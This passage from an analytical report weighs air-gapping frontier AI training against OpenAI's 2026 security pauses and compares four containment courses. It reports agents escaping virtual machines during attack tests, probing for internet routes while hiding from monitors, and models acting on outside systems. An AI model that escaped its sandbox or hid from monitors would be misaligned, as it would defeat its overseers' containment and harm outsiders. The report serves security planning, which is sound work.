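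OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run for longer, restarting it on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The largest run was on hold when OpenAI made its August announcement, and the Hugging Face attack that prompted the new controls took place in July, so the delay lasted at least ten days and probably less than two months.

The September 20 configuration error stopped frontier training until October 1, a pause of up to 11 days, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat.

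OpenAI hasn't said how many chips this affected. If a paused run had used 195,000 chips, as the 60-day run of 10²⁶ operations would, two idle weeks would have cost between $100 million and $200 million at rental prices. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the chips could have done other work. The delay itself may have hurt OpenAI more. Forkast reports that on the day of the August announcement, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal".

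The pauses are good evidence that adding isolation to work already in progress takes a lot of time and effort. A laboratory that waited for a capability threshold before moving its training into an isolated hall would have to review its jobs one by one, as OpenAI did in August, and move files, software and people. Isolating a project from the start avoids most of this work.

OpenAI's pauses are much weaker evidence of how hard it is to work under an air gap. A pause ends, whereas an air gap slows ordinary work every day it is in place. OpenAI's researchers could stay in their offices after each restart, and the company kept managed connections to its clusters at least until October. The August work also included wider monitoring and stricter alignment requirements, so the share of the delay caused by isolation is unknown.

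Some of the time lost to pauses may even count in favour of an air gap. A configuration error can't connect a model to the internet if no cable or radio link leads there, so an air gap would have prevented the September incident and the pause that followed. If it had also covered testing, it would probably have prevented the July attack and removed much of the reason for the August pause.

The two pauses with known lengths add up to about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year. If those were the only interruptions in a year, an air gap that slowed research by more than 7 percent would lose more time than it saved. But both pauses fell within about three months of the July attack. At that rate, pauses would total about 100 days a year, and an air gap would save time unless it slowed research by more than 27 percent. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences, so 7 percent is the better guess. Nobody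 appears to have measured how much an air gap would slow a frontier laboratory, and this rough comparison ignores the harm to outsiders when containment fails.

### Four courses compared

A laboratory deciding how far to go has roughly four options.

| Course | Security gained | Main costs | The right choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a short last stage, with safety training and final tests | Contains the model during its riskiest tests; protects about a month of work until release | A small hall and up to a month's delay for each model | Dangerous tests are the main worry |
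| Isolate all RL | Contains the model whenever it trains with tools; protects the gains from RL until release | A hall that may need hundreds of megawatts, controlled imports, and long waits for new ideas | The base model is already public |
| Isolate all development | Also protects earlier checkpoints, copies used inside the company, and many of the methods | Most research staff and computing inside the boundary, and years of construction | A top-priority attack by a capable state is likely |
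| Offline environments with managed connections | Contains the model as long as the sandboxes hold; does little against theft | Constant monitoring and testing, and a stored copy of the web | Escape is the urgent danger, or stricter facilities aren't ready |

Isolating only a short last stage makes more sense for tests than for training. The July attack happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. The list of flaws is fixed, so staff could carry it into an isolated hall once, along with copies of the affected software. Tests also take far fewer chips than a full RL run, and a developer probably changes them less often than its training environments. Engadget reported that OpenAI has called the live internet unnecessary only for "most evaluation", so some tests may still have to run outside the hall.

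Isolating only the short final stage of training gives weak protection against theft, because a thief can take the checkpoint from just before that stage, which may also refuse fewer harmful requests. A laboratory that isolates only this stage should describe the isolation as a containment measure for dangerous tests.

Premise four nearly holds as originally stated when a developer builds on someone else's open model, as Cursor does, because no earlier checkpoint is worth stealing. A company that adapts an open model for sensitive work and delivers it to a few customers on secured machines would benefit greatly from isolating all of its RL.

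A frontier laboratory that trains its own base benefits less from isolating only part of training. It would have to pay for a large hall and wait 90 days between candidates, while an intruder could still reach the base and most of the methods. The hall would protect the model for longer if the finished weights never left it, and the chance of a leak over 270 days would fall to the 0.7 percent calculated above. But then the staff who use the model in their research would have to work inside, and the laboratory would have isolated much of its development anyway.

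The SL5 Standard proposes isolating **all development**, which is the only one of the four courses that covers earlier checkpoints. It also avoids the problems of a part-time hall, because researchers can revise environments without waiting for a transfer across the isolation boundary and the chips have other work between RL runs. This course is most attractive to a laboratory whose best model is worth more for internal research than for sale, because that model needs no connection to customers.

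Some people with experience in formal security work think nobody will ever adopt the full scheme, because the isolation and supply-chain requirements alone are more than a company would accept. Managers who learn what a given level of assurance requires tend to refuse, adopt something much weaker, and then treat it as equivalent. The sceptics also doubt that even the full scheme could protect a file in constant use for two years against a top-priority operation by a major state.

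OpenAI's record in 2026 supports both sides of the question of whether laboratories would adopt isolation. The company accepted weeks of delay that no law required, which suggests a serious enough incident can change what managers will tolerate. But it has not claimed to use an air gap, and it intends its ban on live internet access to be temporary. An attempted theft by a foreign state might push a laboratory further, especially if a government shared the cost.

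The sceptics' warning about weak substitutes applies especially to partial isolation. A company could put one hall behind an air gap, serve the same weights from ordinary data centres, and truthfully tell officials that its frontier training is air-gapped. The officials might then wrongly believe that the weights were safe. Even if the sceptics are right that strict isolation also fails against the best attackers, it can still make theft slower and more expensive, and it still contains the model.

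A laboratory can start using offline environments with managed connections within weeks, without moving its buildings or staff. This approach directly addresses what went wrong in 2026, when models acted on other people's systems. OpenAI reports that its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or conspicuous. The agents escaped from virtual machines, so containment depended on the remaining layers and on the monitors working throughout.

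This course is expensive, and the spending has to continue because each new model may find weaknesses that the last one missed. OpenAI says it has reserved substantial compute for continuous attacks on its own defences and now considers the results when deciding whether training can go ahead. To guard against theft, the laboratory would still need limits on outgoing data, separate machines for the weights and strict controls on staff access.

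A laboratory can change course, but it cannot move to an air gap quickly. Although it can take its sandboxes offline within a month, a shielded campus takes years to build. A company that chooses managed connections for 2027 and thinks it may need an air gap in 2029 would have to choose sites and design the halls now.
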